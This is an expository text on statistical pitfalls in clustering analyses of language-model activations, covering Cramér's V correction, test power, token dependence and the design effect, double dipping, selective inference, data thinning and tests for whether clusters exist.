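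One solution is to test each layer separately, which replaces 16.8 million paths with twelve tables of four clusters each. Running twelve tests makes a false positive more likely, but dividing the significance threshold by twelve, from 0.05 to about 0.004, compensates for this. Another solution is to combine all paths with fewer than, say, ten inputs into a single category. The researcher should choose this cut-off before looking at the labels, because otherwise they could try several and keep the one that gives the strongest result.

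A sparse cell is sometimes harmless. In the table of cats and dogs, adding a row for the three images that followed other paths would violate Cochran's rule, but the row would contribute at most about 3 to a χ² of 8,782.

### Correcting Cramér's V

V can be misleading well before every input has its own path, because chance alone produces some χ², which raises V. For ten clusters and four labels, the χ² from chance averages about 27, the table's degrees of freedom. With few inputs, that is enough to make V large.

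| Inputs | Typical V from noise in a 10 × 4 table |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 | 0.055 |

A V of 0.56 would look like a strong association in most studies. To correct this bias, Bergsma, in *A bias-correction for Cramér's and Tschuprow's*, subtracts the part of χ²/n that we would expect by chance in a table with r rows and c columns:

φ² = χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1)

If the result is negative, the correction sets it to zero. It also slightly reduces the number of rows and columns:

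r′ = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1) and c′ = c − (c − 1)²/(n − 1)

The corrected V is then √(φ² / (m′ − 1)), where m′ is the smaller of r′ and c′.

Suppose a table of ten clusters and four labels has 30 inputs and χ² = 40. The ordinary V is √(40/90) ≈ 0.67. The correction reduces φ² from 1.333 by 0.931 to 0.402 and the smaller dimension from 4 to c′ = 3.69, so the corrected V is √(0.402/2.69) ≈ 0.39. If every input follows its own path, the correction reduces V from 1 to 0.

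In Bergsma's simulations, the corrected V is more accurate than the ordinary one for tables larger than 2 × 2, especially large tables with few inputs. The two are about equally accurate for 2 × 2 tables. The correction's effect on Smigaj's result for grammatical paths in GPT-2 would therefore depend on the table's size. If the χ² of 95.90 came from 1,228 words in an 8 × 8 table, V would fall from 0.11 to 0.07. In a 2 × 2 table, it would stay at 0.28.

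### How many inputs to detect a real association?

A table can satisfy Cochran's rule and still contain too few inputs to answer the researcher's question. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result if an association of a given strength exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the association.

Power calculations usually express the strength of an association as w, which is √(χ²/n) calculated from the true proportions, not a sample. For a table with two rows or two columns, w is the true value of V. With a threshold of 0.05 and 1 degree of freedom, 80% power requires about 7.85/w² inputs. The examples below assume two clusters of equal size and two equally common labels.

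| w | Animals in cluster 1 and cluster 2 | Inputs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% and 25% | 32 |
| 0.3 | 65% and 35% | 88 |
| 0.1 | 55% and 45% | 785 |

Halving the strength of the association quadruples the number of inputs needed. Larger tables also need more inputs. At a w of 0.3, a 4 × 4 table needs about 175, compared with 88 for a 2 × 2 table.

With twelve words, the chi-squared test would detect an effect size (w) of 0.3 less than a fifth of the time, and Fisher's test even less often. A non-significant result from so few words is therefore very weak evidence that clusters and labels are unrelated.

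### Why small studies overstate effects

Low power also inflates the effect sizes in significant results. With 30 inputs and 1 degree of freedom, χ² exceeds 3.84 only if V is at least √(3.84/30) ≈ 0.36. If the true value is 0.3, every study of this size that reaches significance will overstate it. A normal approximation suggests that about 38% of such studies would reach significance, with an average V of about 0.48. With 88 inputs, the average V among significant studies would be about 0.34.

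Bergsma's correction doesn't solve this problem. It removes the average effect of noise across all samples, but the studies that reach significance are mostly those in which noise strengthened the association by chance. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones. The same thing happens within a study that tests many layers and reports the one with the strongest match. Testing the same layer on new inputs would give a fairer estimate.

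### Collecting more data after a weak result

Running more inputs through a model is usually much cheaper than recruiting more patients for a trial, so a researcher who gets p = 0.03 can often collect more data, and has good reason to. If a study has 80% power, p will fall between 0.01 and 0.05 about 21% of the time when the association is real and 4% of the time when there is none. A result in that range is therefore only about five times as likely with a real association as without one, while a p-value below 0.001 is about 300 times as likely.

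P-values fluctuate as data accumulate, so a researcher who tests after every batch and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 gets several chances at a false positive. The table shows how quickly the false positive rate rises with the number of tests when batches are equal in size. It also shows the threshold that would keep the overall rate at 5% if used for every test.

| Number of tests | False-positive rate at p < 0.05 | Threshold for an overall rate of 5% |
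|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19.3% | 0.011 |

These positions are compatible, because the error rate depends on what the researcher does with each result. Suppose a researcher always doubles the sample after getting p < 0.05, and claims an association only if the combined data are also significant. If no association exists, the researcher will wrongly claim one about 1.7% of the time, so the rule is stricter than a single test. The error rate rises to 8.3% if the researcher accepts a significant first result and collects more data only after a nonsignificant one. It rises in the same way if the researcher extends the sample after p = 0.03, gets p = 0.20 and reports the original result.

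Researchers who might need more data should therefore decide in advance how many times they will test and use the stricter threshold each time. If they can't predict the number of tests, a simpler option is to treat the first batch as exploratory and run the test only on a new batch. In both cases, the cluster centres should stay fixed after the first batch, because running k-means again on the enlarged sample could change the clusters, and the new test would no longer check the original result.

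### When almost everything is significant

Very large samples create the opposite problem to low power, because even tiny associations become significant. With a million tokens, each counted as a separate observation, a V of 0.002 is enough for p < 0.05. This could mean that 50.1% of the tokens in one cluster are nouns, compared with 49.9% in the other. Clusters and labels are rarely completely unrelated, since both may depend on word length, frequency or position in the sentence, and a test with enough tokens will eventually detect the connection.

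A method that keeps everything below a p-value threshold can therefore let through very weak associations. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) look for neurons related to grammar in Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. A neuron here is one of the 14,336 numbers that each layer calculates in an intermediate step. They estimate which neurons contribute most to the model's prediction of the next word, and count how often each appears among the top contributors for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Then they use a chi-squared test to compare these counts with the overall mix of word classes, and keep the neurons with p < 0.05.

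They describe this step as retaining only neurons with a strong association with one or a few grammatical categories, but the threshold doesn't guarantee that. If the four classes were equally common and a neuron appeared 10,000 times, it would pass if nouns and verbs each made up 25.7% of its appearances and adjectives and adverbs each made up 24.3%. They also select the 100 most frequent neurons per word class in each of 32 layers, which gives up to 12,800 neurons to test. With 12,800 tests at a threshold of 0.05, about 640 neurons would pass by chance even if none had any connection with grammar.

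Besides applying the filter, Saki Norouzi and colleagues train a classifier to predict the word class from the selected neurons in a separate part of their data. They also compare the effect of disabling those neurons with the effect of disabling random ones. For the filter, a minimum V would be more useful than a p-value threshold because it would exclude neurons with only a slight preference, however many times they appeared.

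## Can every token be counted as a separate observation?

A million separate observations can make almost any association statistically significant, but a million tokens may not amount to that many. The chi-squared test assumes that observations are independent, meaning that knowing one tells us nothing about the others. Tokens from the same text usually violate this assumption, and repeated runs of the same prompt can too.

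When k-means put five animals and one tool in one cluster, and one animal and five tools in the other, χ² was 5.33 and the exact p-value was 0.080. As an extreme case, suppose the researcher feeds each of the twelve words to the model ten times, and each word produces the same activation every time. The table now has 120 entries in the same proportions. χ² rises to 53.3 and the p-value falls to about 3 × 10⁻¹³, although the researcher has learned nothing new about animals or tools.

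Tokens from one text aren't exact copies of each other. The problem is to work out how much new information each one adds.

### Why tokens from one text resemble each other

A transformer computes each token's activation partly from the tokens before it, so tokens in the same text share much of their context. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a token's activation from a combination of earlier tokens' activations. With 500 earlier tokens, they accounted for up to 80% of its variance. This doesn't mean any two tokens have a correlation of 0.8, because the figure is for 500 activations combined. Some of the fit would also occur by chance. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture about an eighth of the variance of an unrelated random vector.

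In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measure the average similarity of two activations a given number of tokens apart, on a scale where unrelated activations average 0. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, the similarity declines slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers. The same text therefore provides fewer independent observations in a late layer than in an early one.

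Much of this similarity seems to come from content that lasts for many tokens, such as the topic. When Cagnetta and Acevedo removed the most persistent sparse autoencoder features from the activations, the similarity fell. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that a feature's signal fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. We therefore expect clusters that reflect a text's topic to violate independence more than clusters that reflect grammar, which changes from word to word.

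### Fifty responses that a classifier can tell apart

Bogdan demonstrated the problem in a 2025 LessWrong post, *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*. He had R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. He recorded the residual stream at layer 10 for every token, which gave over 10,000 activations. He then trained a logistic regression classifier to identify which of the 50 responses a token came from.

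The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. This was so high that Bogdan worried he had made an error. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 65%, which he considered more believable. Either figure shows that the tokens contain a lot of information about which response they came from.

The way he split the data helps to explain the high accuracy. He used five-fold cross-validation, which trains the classifier on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, repeated five times. If the split assigns tokens at random, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of a test token's two immediate neighbours is in the training data. The classifier can then do well by recognising near-duplicates.

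Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents its own uncertainty, and trains a classifier to predict from each token whether the final answer will be correct. A classifier that can recognise the 50 responses can learn which ones ended in a correct answer. It would then score well on this test but fail on a new question.

Clusters can mislead in the same way. If most of a cluster's tokens come from eight responses, and six of those happen to be correct, the cluster will seem to be associated with correct answers. The table will show hundreds of tokens in support, but most of them will come from only eight responses.

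### The design effect

Survey researchers have long dealt with this problem, because people from the same school or neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. They call such data "clustered", in a sense unrelated to k-means clustering. Walker and Young warn that analyses of national education surveys give incorrect results if they don't adjust for how the survey chose its participants.

The usual measure of the problem is the design effect:

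D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tokens per response and ρ is the within-response correlation. It is 0 if two tokens from one response are no more alike than tokens from different responses, and 1 if all tokens in a response are the same. Dividing the number of tokens by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would provide as much information.

The formula comes from the variance of the number of tokens in a response that fall in cluster 1. If the response's m tokens were independent, this variance would be m times the variance for one token. If every two tokens have correlation ρ, each token also adds ρ times the one-token variance for each of the m − 1 others. The total is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent tokens.

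For clusters, we can estimate ρ by checking how often two tokens from the same response share a cluster:

ρ = (S − C) / (1 − C)

S is the observed share of token pairs within a response that fall in the same cluster, and C is the share expected by chance, the sum of the squared cluster proportions. With two equal clusters, C is 0.5. If 55% of pairs share a cluster, ρ is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The calculation should include all pairs within a response, because neighbouring tokens are more alike than distant ones and using only neighbours would overestimate ρ.

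Suppose a researcher has 50 responses of 200 tokens each, divides the tokens into two equal clusters, and tests whether a token's cluster is associated with whether its response ended in a correct answer. The test on all 10,000 tokens gives χ² = 60 (p of about 10⁻¹⁴). If ρ is 0.1, D is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the tokens carry about as much information as 478 independent observations.

The simplest adjustment is to divide χ² by D. This is the first-order version of a correction by the statisticians J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott, which SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes for tables with one variable. The adjustment reduces χ² from 60 to about 2.9 and raises the p-value to 0.09. The table below shows how much the result depends on ρ.

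| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Corrected χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 60 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 3,344 | 20.1 | 0.000007 |
| 0.05 | 11.0 | 913 | 5.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 478 | 2.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Cramér's V is 0.08 in every row because it depends only on the counts in the contingency table. But the V expected by chance is higher when tokens are correlated. It is about 0.05 when ρ is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for independent tokens, so this correlation puts the observed V much closer to chance.

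Lengthening the responses adds little to the effective sample size. With a ρ of 0.1, increasing the length of 50 responses from 200 to 2,000 tokens each would raise it only from 478 to 498, and no length could raise it above 500. Spreading the original 10,000 tokens over 1,000 responses of ten tokens each would give an effective sample size of about 5,260.

Dividing by a single D works here because there are only two clusters and every token in a response has the same label. With more clusters, each cluster can have its own ρ. According to SAS, the first-order correction for a table with two variables depends on the design effects of both the cells and the row and column totals. A second-order correction also requires the full covariance matrix of the estimated proportions.

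### When labels vary within a response

Word class changes from token to token, so a test of clusters against word classes is less affected by shared context. Correlation within a response inflates χ² only if both the clusters and the labels are correlated. In a table with two clusters and two labels, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂, where m is the number of tokens per response, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations within a response for clusters and labels. If ρ₁ is 0.1 and ρ₂ is 0.02, responses of 200 tokens have a design effect of only about 1.4.

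However, repeated words are another source of dependence in such a test. If "time" appears 300 times in a set of texts, nearly all of its occurrences will be nouns, and in an early layer most of them will probably share a cluster. These 300 tokens come from many texts, but they are evidence about only one word. A neuron that responded only to "time" could even pass the filter that Saki Norouzi and colleagues used to find neurons related to grammar. To draw conclusions about nouns in general, a researcher should therefore count different words, not tokens.

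### How to get independent observations

The simplest remedy is to keep one token per response, such as the last one before the answer. Bogdan once did this as a quick solution. The researcher should choose the position before looking at the results. In the example above, this leaves only 50 observations and reduces the test's power, but running more questions can make up for that.

Averaging wastes less data. The researcher can calculate the share of tokens in cluster 1 for each response, then compare the shares for correct and incorrect responses. If the responses are about equally long, this gives about the same result as the corrected χ². The researcher also doesn't need to estimate ρ, because the differences between responses already reflect it.

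Averaging each response's activations before clustering would test whether responses form clusters, rather than whether tokens do. A response with half its tokens in each of two distant clusters would have an average between them, where there might be no tokens. Averaging over a smaller unit can also leave some of the dependence. For example, Okcu and colleagues clustered the average activations of sentences, but sentences from the same attempt at the grid world still share a context.

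Bogdan tested whether two measures of how strongly sentences influence other sentences were correlated in 20 chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Each chain provided between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs of values. Instead of pooling the more than 100,000 pairs, he calculated one correlation per chain and reported the average, noting that 18 of the 20 correlations were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.04% of the time.

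He also describes how pooling could mislead. Suppose the relationship was positive in 11 chains and negative in 9, and each chain contributed 10,000 points. Pooling would count 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, which gives a χ² of 2,000. But a split among 20 chains at least as uneven as 11 to 9 would occur by chance 82% of the time.

In cross-validation, all tokens from a response should go into the same fold, so that the classifier is tested on new responses. This makes the accuracy meaningful, but as Bogdan points out, the classifier may still learn patterns specific to the training responses and so perform worse. A researcher who tests clusters this way should also calculate the cluster centres from the training responses alone.

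Permutation tests need a similar precaution. If each response has a single label, the researcher should shuffle the labels between whole responses, so that all 200 tokens in a response still share a label. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens would treat the 10,000 tokens as independent observations, and the p-value would be far too small.

Multilevel regression, which models variation within and between responses together, is also an option. Bogdan considers it technically the most proper method for data like his, but advises against it in interpretability research because most readers won't know it.

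### Repeated runs of one prompt

Many responses sampled from the same prompt are independent observations of how the model responds to that prompt. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to name as many animals as they could. Such lists tend to run through several related animals, for example sea creatures, before switching to another category. Leckie and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' activations differ before a switch.

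Leckie and colleagues ran the same prompt with 100 random seeds, the numbers that start the random sampling of words, to get 100 lists of animals from each model. Gemma-2-9B named 36 animals per list on average, or about 3,600 in total, but they treated each seed as one observation. For example, they calculated the difference in activation within each list between animals that began a new category and animals that continued the current one, then tested whether the average of these differences was zero. A list with 60 animals therefore counted the same as one with 30.

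They say that all their tests follow this rule, but one does not. In a steering experiment, they changed the model's activations by adding a direction associated with switching, then compared the results with those for a random direction of the same length. For this comparison, they pooled the individual switches from all the lists and used Fisher's exact test, which treats every step from one animal to the next as independent.

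Their strongest result holds despite the pooling. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 26 raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70. If each condition had 100 lists of 35 steps, and the random direction left the rate at 0.29, the pooled χ² would be about 1,180. Even if the steps within each list were perfectly correlated, dividing by 35 would leave a χ² of about 34, with a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

Smaller effects might not remain significant after correcting for correlation within lists. A rise from 0.29 to 0.33 would give a pooled χ² of 13.1 and a p-value of 0.0003. With a within-list correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 4.4, χ² would fall to 3.0 and the p-value would rise to 0.08. The correction could therefore change which layers appear to have a significant effect.

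All 100 lists also came from the same prompt. They can show how a model behaves when asked for animals in those words, but a claim about semantic search in general would require testing other categories and wordings, and counting each prompt as one observation. Leckie and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other search tasks or to natural speech.

### What if the inputs are single words?

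When a researcher feeds words to a model one at a time, each activation depends only on its own word, not on shared context. Whether the words count as independent observations still depends on how the researcher chose them and what conclusion the researcher wants to draw.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model separates living from non-living things. They choose eight words from each of six categories: mammals, birds, trees, tools, vehicles and furniture. K-means puts all the mammals, birds and trees in one cluster and everything else in the other. A test on the 48 words gives χ² = 48 and a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹².

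But words from the same category are likely to share a cluster whether or not the model distinguishes living from non-living things. If k-means simply kept each category together and put three in each cluster, there would be 20 ways to choose the three for the first cluster. Two of these separate living from non-living things perfectly, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. The researcher effectively has six observations and needs more categories, since adding more mammals won't help.

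Leckie and colleagues took a similar precaution when they trained a classifier to detect switches from activations. No animal category appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising, say, sea animals. It still performed well above chance. At its best layer in Gemma-2-9B, it ranked a switch above a non-switch 87% of the time using the activation at the switch itself, and 72% using the one just before.

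Related word forms create a milder version of the problem. The 1,228 words in Smigaj's study of GPT-2 would not all be independent if the list included sets such as "walks", "walked" and "walking". If, hypothetically, the words came in families of four, with within-family correlations of 0.5 for both path and word class, the design effect would be about 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. Dividing χ² by this would reduce it from 95.90 to about 55. That would still be highly significant in a table with two paths and two word classes, but not in one with eight of each.

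Researchers also choose words that come easily to mind. "Horse" and "hammer" are more typical of their categories than "axolotl" and "awl", and a model may separate typical examples more clearly. A test on hand-picked words can therefore show an association among those words, but not that it holds for animals and tools in general. Drawing the words at random from a dictionary or a published word list would support the broader claim.

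If a researcher puts each of twelve words into ten sentences, such as "I saw a horse" and "The horse was old", this gives 120 activations, but the sample size for a claim about animals and tools is still twelve. The researcher can average each word's activations over its ten sentences, which reduces the influence of any particular wording, and then run the test on the twelve averages.

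## Why does clustering find groups in random data?

Averaging each word's activations gives a study independent observations, but the study can still go wrong if it uses the same observations to form clusters and to test whether those clusters differ, as researchers often do. The clusters will nearly always differ, even when the data are random noise, because k-means puts similar points together.

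### One hundred random numbers

Suppose a researcher draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then runs k-means with two clusters. The boundary will fall close to 0, with about 50 numbers on each side. The upper and lower halves of the distribution have means of ±√(2/π) ≈ ±0.80, and each half has a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.60.

A t-test divides the difference between two means by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Here the standard error is 0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.12, so t is 1.60/0.12, or about 13. The p-value is about 10⁻²³, although all the numbers came from a single distribution.

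The t-test assumes that the researcher formed the groups without looking at the numbers. If so, random numbers give a t between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. If k-means forms the groups, t is usually between about 11 and 15, so 13 is a typical value for noise. A larger sample makes the error worse, because t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 numbers, t would be about 132.

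Silhouette scores can be misleading in the same way. When a normal distribution is cut in half, the average score is about 0.55, which counts as "reasonable structure" under a common rule of thumb. Scores tend to be much lower in high-dimensional spaces, so no single threshold separates real groups from noise.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this error double dipping, or circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned their field about it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to characterise the variables and then to draw statistical inferences about them.

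In that guide's example, researchers record a population of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then split the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, and the neurons that started low seem to have become more active. Noise alone would produce this result. If both measurements were random draws like the 100 numbers above, the low half would average −0.80 before the manipulation and 0 after it.

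An interpretability researcher might cluster the activations at one layer, test each of the layer's 2,880 dimensions for a difference between clusters, and present the significant ones as the neurons that distinguish the clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) points out that such differences may come entirely from the clustering step. Geneticists face the same problem when they cluster cells by gene activity and then look for genes that differ between the clusters. Seurat, a popular program for this work, runs these tests with a note to interpret the p-values cautiously.

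### Why new data don't solve the problem

Holding out some of the data, the usual remedy for testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, does not work here. Suppose the researcher runs k-means on the first 100 numbers, draws 100 new ones, assigns each to the nearer cluster centre and runs the t-test on the new numbers alone. The t-statistic would again be about 13, because every new number above the boundary goes into the upper cluster, which gives that cluster a higher mean by construction. Although the centres came from other data, the assignments still depend on the values that the researcher is testing.

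Testing a different layer doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the researcher clusters a value at layer 11 and tests the corresponding value at layer 12. If the two values have a correlation of 0.9, as they might in a residual stream, t would be about 10. A t this large would show that the layers contain similar information, but it isn't evidence that the activations at either layer form separate groups.

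A researcher can, however, validly test clusters against labels that were not used to form them. If the researcher flips a coin for each of the 100 numbers, heads will be about equally common in the two clusters, no matter how much the clusters differ in value. K-means did not use the coin flips, so it could not have grouped the numbers by them. For the same reason, a researcher can test clusters of words against the labels "animal" and "tool" without holding out any words.

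Labels can still influence the clusters indirectly. A researcher might try several values of k and keep the one that best matches the labels. Or they might notice that many inputs in a cluster mention food, name it the food cluster, and then count how many of its members fit the name. In both cases, they should fix the cluster centres and the definition of the label, then test them on new inputs. Someone who doesn't know the cluster assignments should do the labelling. Labels from a classifier trained on the same activations aren't independent, because the classifier and k-means use the same numbers.

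### Selective inference

To test for differences in the activations themselves, a researcher can use selective inference. This method compares the observed difference only with those that noise could produce in datasets that would have led to the same clusters, whereas an ordinary test compares it with every difference that noise could produce.

Gao, Bien and Witten developed such a test in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020). It applies to an algorithm that starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. They first simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 random points in two dimensions and divided each dataset into three clusters. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values, both on the original points and on held-out points that they assigned to the existing clusters.

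To correct this, they slide the two clusters toward or away from each other along the line between their centres, and check at which distances the algorithm still returns the same two clusters. In one of their examples, the centres were 4 units apart, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then the probability of a distance of at least 4 if the true means are equal, given that the distance is at least 2.8.

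For the 100 random numbers, the two centres are 1.6 apart. If we know the standard deviation of the noise is 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.2. The difference is eight standard errors, which gives an ordinary p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. But the two numbers on either side of the boundary are typically about 0.025 apart. If the halves moved closer together by more than this, they would overlap and k-means would return different clusters. The selective test therefore compares 1.6 only with distances of at least 1.575, and the p-value becomes about 0.37.

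The result depends heavily on the gap between the clusters. With the same centres and an empty gap of 0.25, the selective p-value would be about 0.0001.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means. The test considers only datasets that would give the same assignments at every step of the algorithm, because accounting for all the ways k-means could reach the same final clusters would be too difficult. This restriction can make the test less likely to detect real differences.

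Chen and Witten tested the method on pixels from MNIST, the handwritten digits that İrsoy and Alpaydın used. They divided 1,500 images of zeros into six clusters. The ordinary p-values were extremely small for every pair of clusters, even though the average images looked alike. Most of the selective p-values were not small, and the small ones mostly belonged to pairs that looked quite different. When they repeated the test on a mixture of zeros, ones, threes and eights, the selective p-values were small, as they should be.

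This shows that a significant result from an ordinary test for differences between İrsoy and Alpaydın's clusters would not have supported their claim that the four main paths for zeros reflect four styles of writing. It doesn't test the claim directly, because they clustered a network's activations rather than pixels.

Rejecting the selective null hypothesis doesn't prove that there are separate groups either. In Gao and colleagues' model, each point can have its own true mean, plus random noise, and the test compares the average true means of two clusters. The two halves of the 1,000 words spread evenly along a line have different average true means, so with very little noise the test could correctly reject the null hypothesis even though the line has no gap.

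### Data thinning

Data thinning is another way to avoid double dipping. It divides every point into two parts, instead of dividing the points into two sets. The researcher forms clusters from the first parts and tests for differences between those clusters in the second parts. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for dividing points from several distributions, including the normal distribution.

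The researcher thins a normal variable into equal parts by halving each value, then adding a random number to one half and subtracting it from the other. If the original values have a standard deviation of 1, the random numbers need a standard deviation of 0.5. For example, a value of 1.2 and a random number of 0.3 give parts of 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2.

Both parts contain half of the original value, which makes them positively correlated, but the random number enters them with opposite signs, which has the reverse effect. With the right amount of noise, the two effects cancel and the parts are independent. If the researcher clusters the first parts of the 100 numbers, the second parts will then differ between clusters only by chance. But if the numbers come from two real groups, both parts of each number will reflect its group, so the second parts will differ between clusters by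 more than chance would produce.

To add the right amount of noise, the researcher has to know the variance. As Neufeld and colleagues show, the covariance between the two parts is

ε(1 − ε)(σ² − σ̃²)

where ε is the share of the original value that goes into the first part, σ² is the true variance and σ̃² is the variance that the researcher assumes. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the researcher assumes 0.5. With equal parts, the covariance is 0.125 and the correlation is 1/3. For 100 random numbers, the t-test on the second parts would then give about 2.8, which is significant although there are no groups. Assuming too large a variance makes the correlation negative, and the second parts then differ in the opposite direction.

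Thinning can also help researchers choose the number of clusters. Each additional cluster improves the fit to the data used to form the clusters, so Neufeld and colleagues clustered one part of their simulated data and measured the fit on the other. The average fit was best at the true number of clusters, both with four clusters in two dimensions and with ten in 100 dimensions. In these simulations, they knew the distribution parameter that thinning requires.

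### Testing whether groups exist

Selective inference tests a particular pair of clusters. Other tests check whether a dataset contains any groups, which *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) describes as a fundamentally different hypothesis. These dataset-level tests differ mainly in how they define data without groups.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced the gap statistic. It compares the spread within clusters with the spread that the same algorithm would produce on data without groups. In the usual version, the comparison data are spread evenly over a box that covers the range of the real data. For each number of clusters, k, the gap is

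Gap(k) = E*[log W(k)] − log W(k)

where W(k) is the spread within clusters in the real data and E* is the average over the simulated datasets. The researcher chooses the smallest k for which adding another cluster doesn't increase the gap by more than its simulation error. The answer can be one, meaning that the data form a single group.

Splitting evenly spread numbers in half reduces the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres to 25% of its original value, while splitting a normal distribution in half reduces it only to 36%. The gap statistic uses evenly spread data as its reference for data without groups. Because a second cluster helps the normal distribution less than it helps the reference, the statistic correctly indicates a single cluster. For two equal groups with centres six standard deviations apart, the sum falls to about 10%, and the statistic indicates two clusters.

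*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites evidence that the gap statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters and can fail if clusters have different densities. The result can also depend on software settings. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the standard function in the R programming language uses plain distances by default, while Tibshirani and colleagues proposed squared ones. The function also offers five rules for choosing the number of clusters. In an example with eight gap values, choosing the first peak gives three clusters and choosing the highest gives six. A study that uses the gap statistic should therefore report its settings.

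SigClust's null hypothesis is that the data come from a single normal distribution. Its test statistic is the cluster index. With the data split into two clusters, this is the sum of squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre, divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure. The researcher calculates the index for the real data, estimates the variance in each principal direction, and simulates many normal datasets with those variances. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with an index at least as low as that of the real data.

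For large samples from a normal distribution, Huang and colleagues show that the index is

1 − (2/π) × λ₁/Σλ

where λ₁ is the variance in the direction with the most variance and Σλ is the total variance. In one dimension this is about 0.36, the square of the 0.60 standard deviation within each half. If the main direction accounts for 50% of the variance, the index is 0.68, and if it accounts for 10%, the index is 0.94. We can't tell whether an index of, say, 0.7 is low without knowing how the variance is distributed.

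*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) applies the same idea to hierarchical clustering.

A significant SigClust result only shows that the data don't fit a single normal distribution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform data, among others, may also give a significant result. For 100 evenly spread numbers, the index is about 0.25. For 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, it averages about 0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. SigClust would therefore reject the null hypothesis for the evenly spread numbers, although they have no gap. Huang and colleagues also found that the original version of SigClust produced too many false positives when one direction had far more variance than the others. Their revised method of estimating the variances reduces this problem.

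The null hypothesis of the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, is only that the distribution has a single peak, whatever its shape. The dip is the largest difference between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. To get a p-value, researchers usually compare the dip with those of random samples from a uniform distribution.

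The dip test can miss real groups that overlap. Two normal groups of equal size and standard deviation produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The test also works in only one dimension, so the researcher has to choose a direction along which to examine the activations. If they choose the line between two k-means centres, they may be double dipping again.

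The table shows what these tests would usually conclude from 100 numbers.

| Source of the numbers | Cluster index | Gap statistic | SigClust | Dip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 0.36 | One group | Not significant | Not significant |
| One uniform distribution | 0.25 | One group | Significant | Not significant |
| Two normal groups, centres 6 standard deviations apart | 0.10 | Two groups | Significant | Significant |

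The dip test is the most relevant for a claim that activations form distinct groups with few between them, because its null hypothesis allows continuous distributions of many shapes. SigClust is more useful for ruling out the simplest explanation, that k-means has divided a single normally distributed cloud.

### Applying these tests to language models

Researchers seem to have rarely applied selective inference, data thinning or SigClust to language model activations. Many of the published applications are in genetics. The methods could also help interpretability researchers, but activations don't fit their assumptions well.

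Selective inference and data thinning for normally distributed data both require the researcher to know how much of the variation is noise. Gene counts contain measurement noise that researchers can describe with a statistical model, but a language model usually produces the same activation each time it processes the same text, apart from small rounding differences. The "noise" would have to be the variation between inputs of the same kind. To measure it, the researcher would need to know which inputs belong together, which is what they hope to learn from the clusters.

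Chen and Witten offer two partial solutions. One is to estimate the variance from the data with a method less sensitive to differences between groups. The other is to whiten the data, transforming them so that all dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. But whitening requires estimating the variance of every dimension and the covariance of every pair, which is about 4.1 million values for a layer with 2,880 dimensions.

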